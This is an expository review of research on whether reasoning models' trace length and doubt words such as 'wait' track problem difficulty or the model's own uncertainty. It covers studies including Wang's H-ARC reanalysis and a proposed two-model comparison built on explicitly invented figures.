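Wrong answers usually come with longer reasoning than correct ones. In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, though the two groups overlapped substantially. Differences in question difficulty alone could explain this gap.

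Length is still related to answer quality, however, when researchers compare attempts at the same problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that harder questions require longer reasoning, but that shorter attempts at any one question are preferable. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that length predicts errors after adjusting for difficulty, and attributes this to reasoning training. Althoubi disputes that explanation because, on open-ended mathematics, length predicted errors no better with reasoning on than off, and predicted them best, with an AUROC of 0.965, in a model without reasoning training.

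Length also depends on factors unrelated to difficulty or doubt. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from 8,003 tokens to 3,762 when the same MATH-500 problems appeared within a long input. In maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, trace length had almost no correlation (0.02) with the length of the search required when the mazes differed from those in training. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that models sometimes wrote at great length on problems that should need hardly any computation. An unfamiliar problem could make a model uncertain, but it could also leave the model without a learned pattern for when to stop.

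Even when a model writes more in its wrong attempts at a problem than in its correct ones, it may not have detected any error. A model that tries ideas until one fits, as in Countdown, will write more in attempts where nothing fits. Error detection would produce the same lengths, so length alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Two models that fail on different problems

A researcher could test whether reasoning length follows a model's own uncertainty or the problem's general difficulty by comparing two models that are equally good on average but have different weaknesses. For example, model A might be good at algebra and poor at geometry, and model B the reverse. The figures below are invented.

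| Problems | A's success rate | B's success rate | A's average length | B's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 80% | 30% | 4,000 tokens | 9,000 tokens |
| Geometry | 30% | 80% | 6,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens |

Averaged over the two models, both sets are equally hard, with a success rate of 55%. The quantity of interest is how much longer A becomes on geometry, compared with the same change in B:

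(6,000 − 4,000) − (7,000 − 9,000) = 4,000 tokens

If length depended only on general difficulty, this figure would be about zero. The calculation cancels out anything that lengthens both models' geometry solutions, as well as B's tendency to write more. It also works for the number of doubts per thousand tokens.

Failed attempts may be long simply because the model can't find a solution, so the researcher should estimate success rates from one batch of attempts and measure length and expressed doubt only in the correct attempts from another. Even then, a positive result would show only that each model responds to the subjects it is weak in. Model A could have learnt to be cautious in geometry without detecting an error in any particular solution. To show that a model detects such errors, the researcher would have to compare its right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

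The closest published study, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), reanalysed attempts by people and six reasoning models. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Wang compared models that failed a puzzle with models that solved the same puzzle, which held difficulty constant.

Failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones on the same puzzle. By the fitted model's estimate, traces would be about 3.4 times as long on a puzzle that no language model solved as on one that they all solved. Length therefore tracked mostly the puzzle's difficulty and, to a lesser extent, whether the attempt succeeded. Among people, by contrast, successful attempts at a puzzle took longer than failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early.

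Failed traces on H-ARC also contained more expressions of doubt, with 0.43 more words such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than successful traces when the puzzle, model and trace length were held constant. This is some of the best evidence so far that doubt reflects more than the difficulty of the puzzle. The pattern did not extend to Cortes, a test of relational reasoning, where failed traces contained more repetition instead. When Wang analysed each model separately on Cortes, successful traces were longer than failed ones, but each model had made only five to eight errors.

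Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the study has no success rate for any pair of model and puzzle. It can't show whether a model wrote more because it was unsure from the start, or because the attempt went wrong and it kept searching. The H-ARC results also rest on few successes. Qwen's QwQ-32B solved 20 of 400 puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 of 298. A solver that fails can often see that its rule does not fit the examples, so "wait" may be a response to that visible mismatch and require no private information.

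Wang proposes having the same models attempt the same puzzles repeatedly with randomly assigned token budgets, to measure how much writing more raises the chance of success. If larger budgets helped most on the puzzles where a model tended to write more, its extra writing would be useful, whether an internal signal or a fixed search procedure had produced it.
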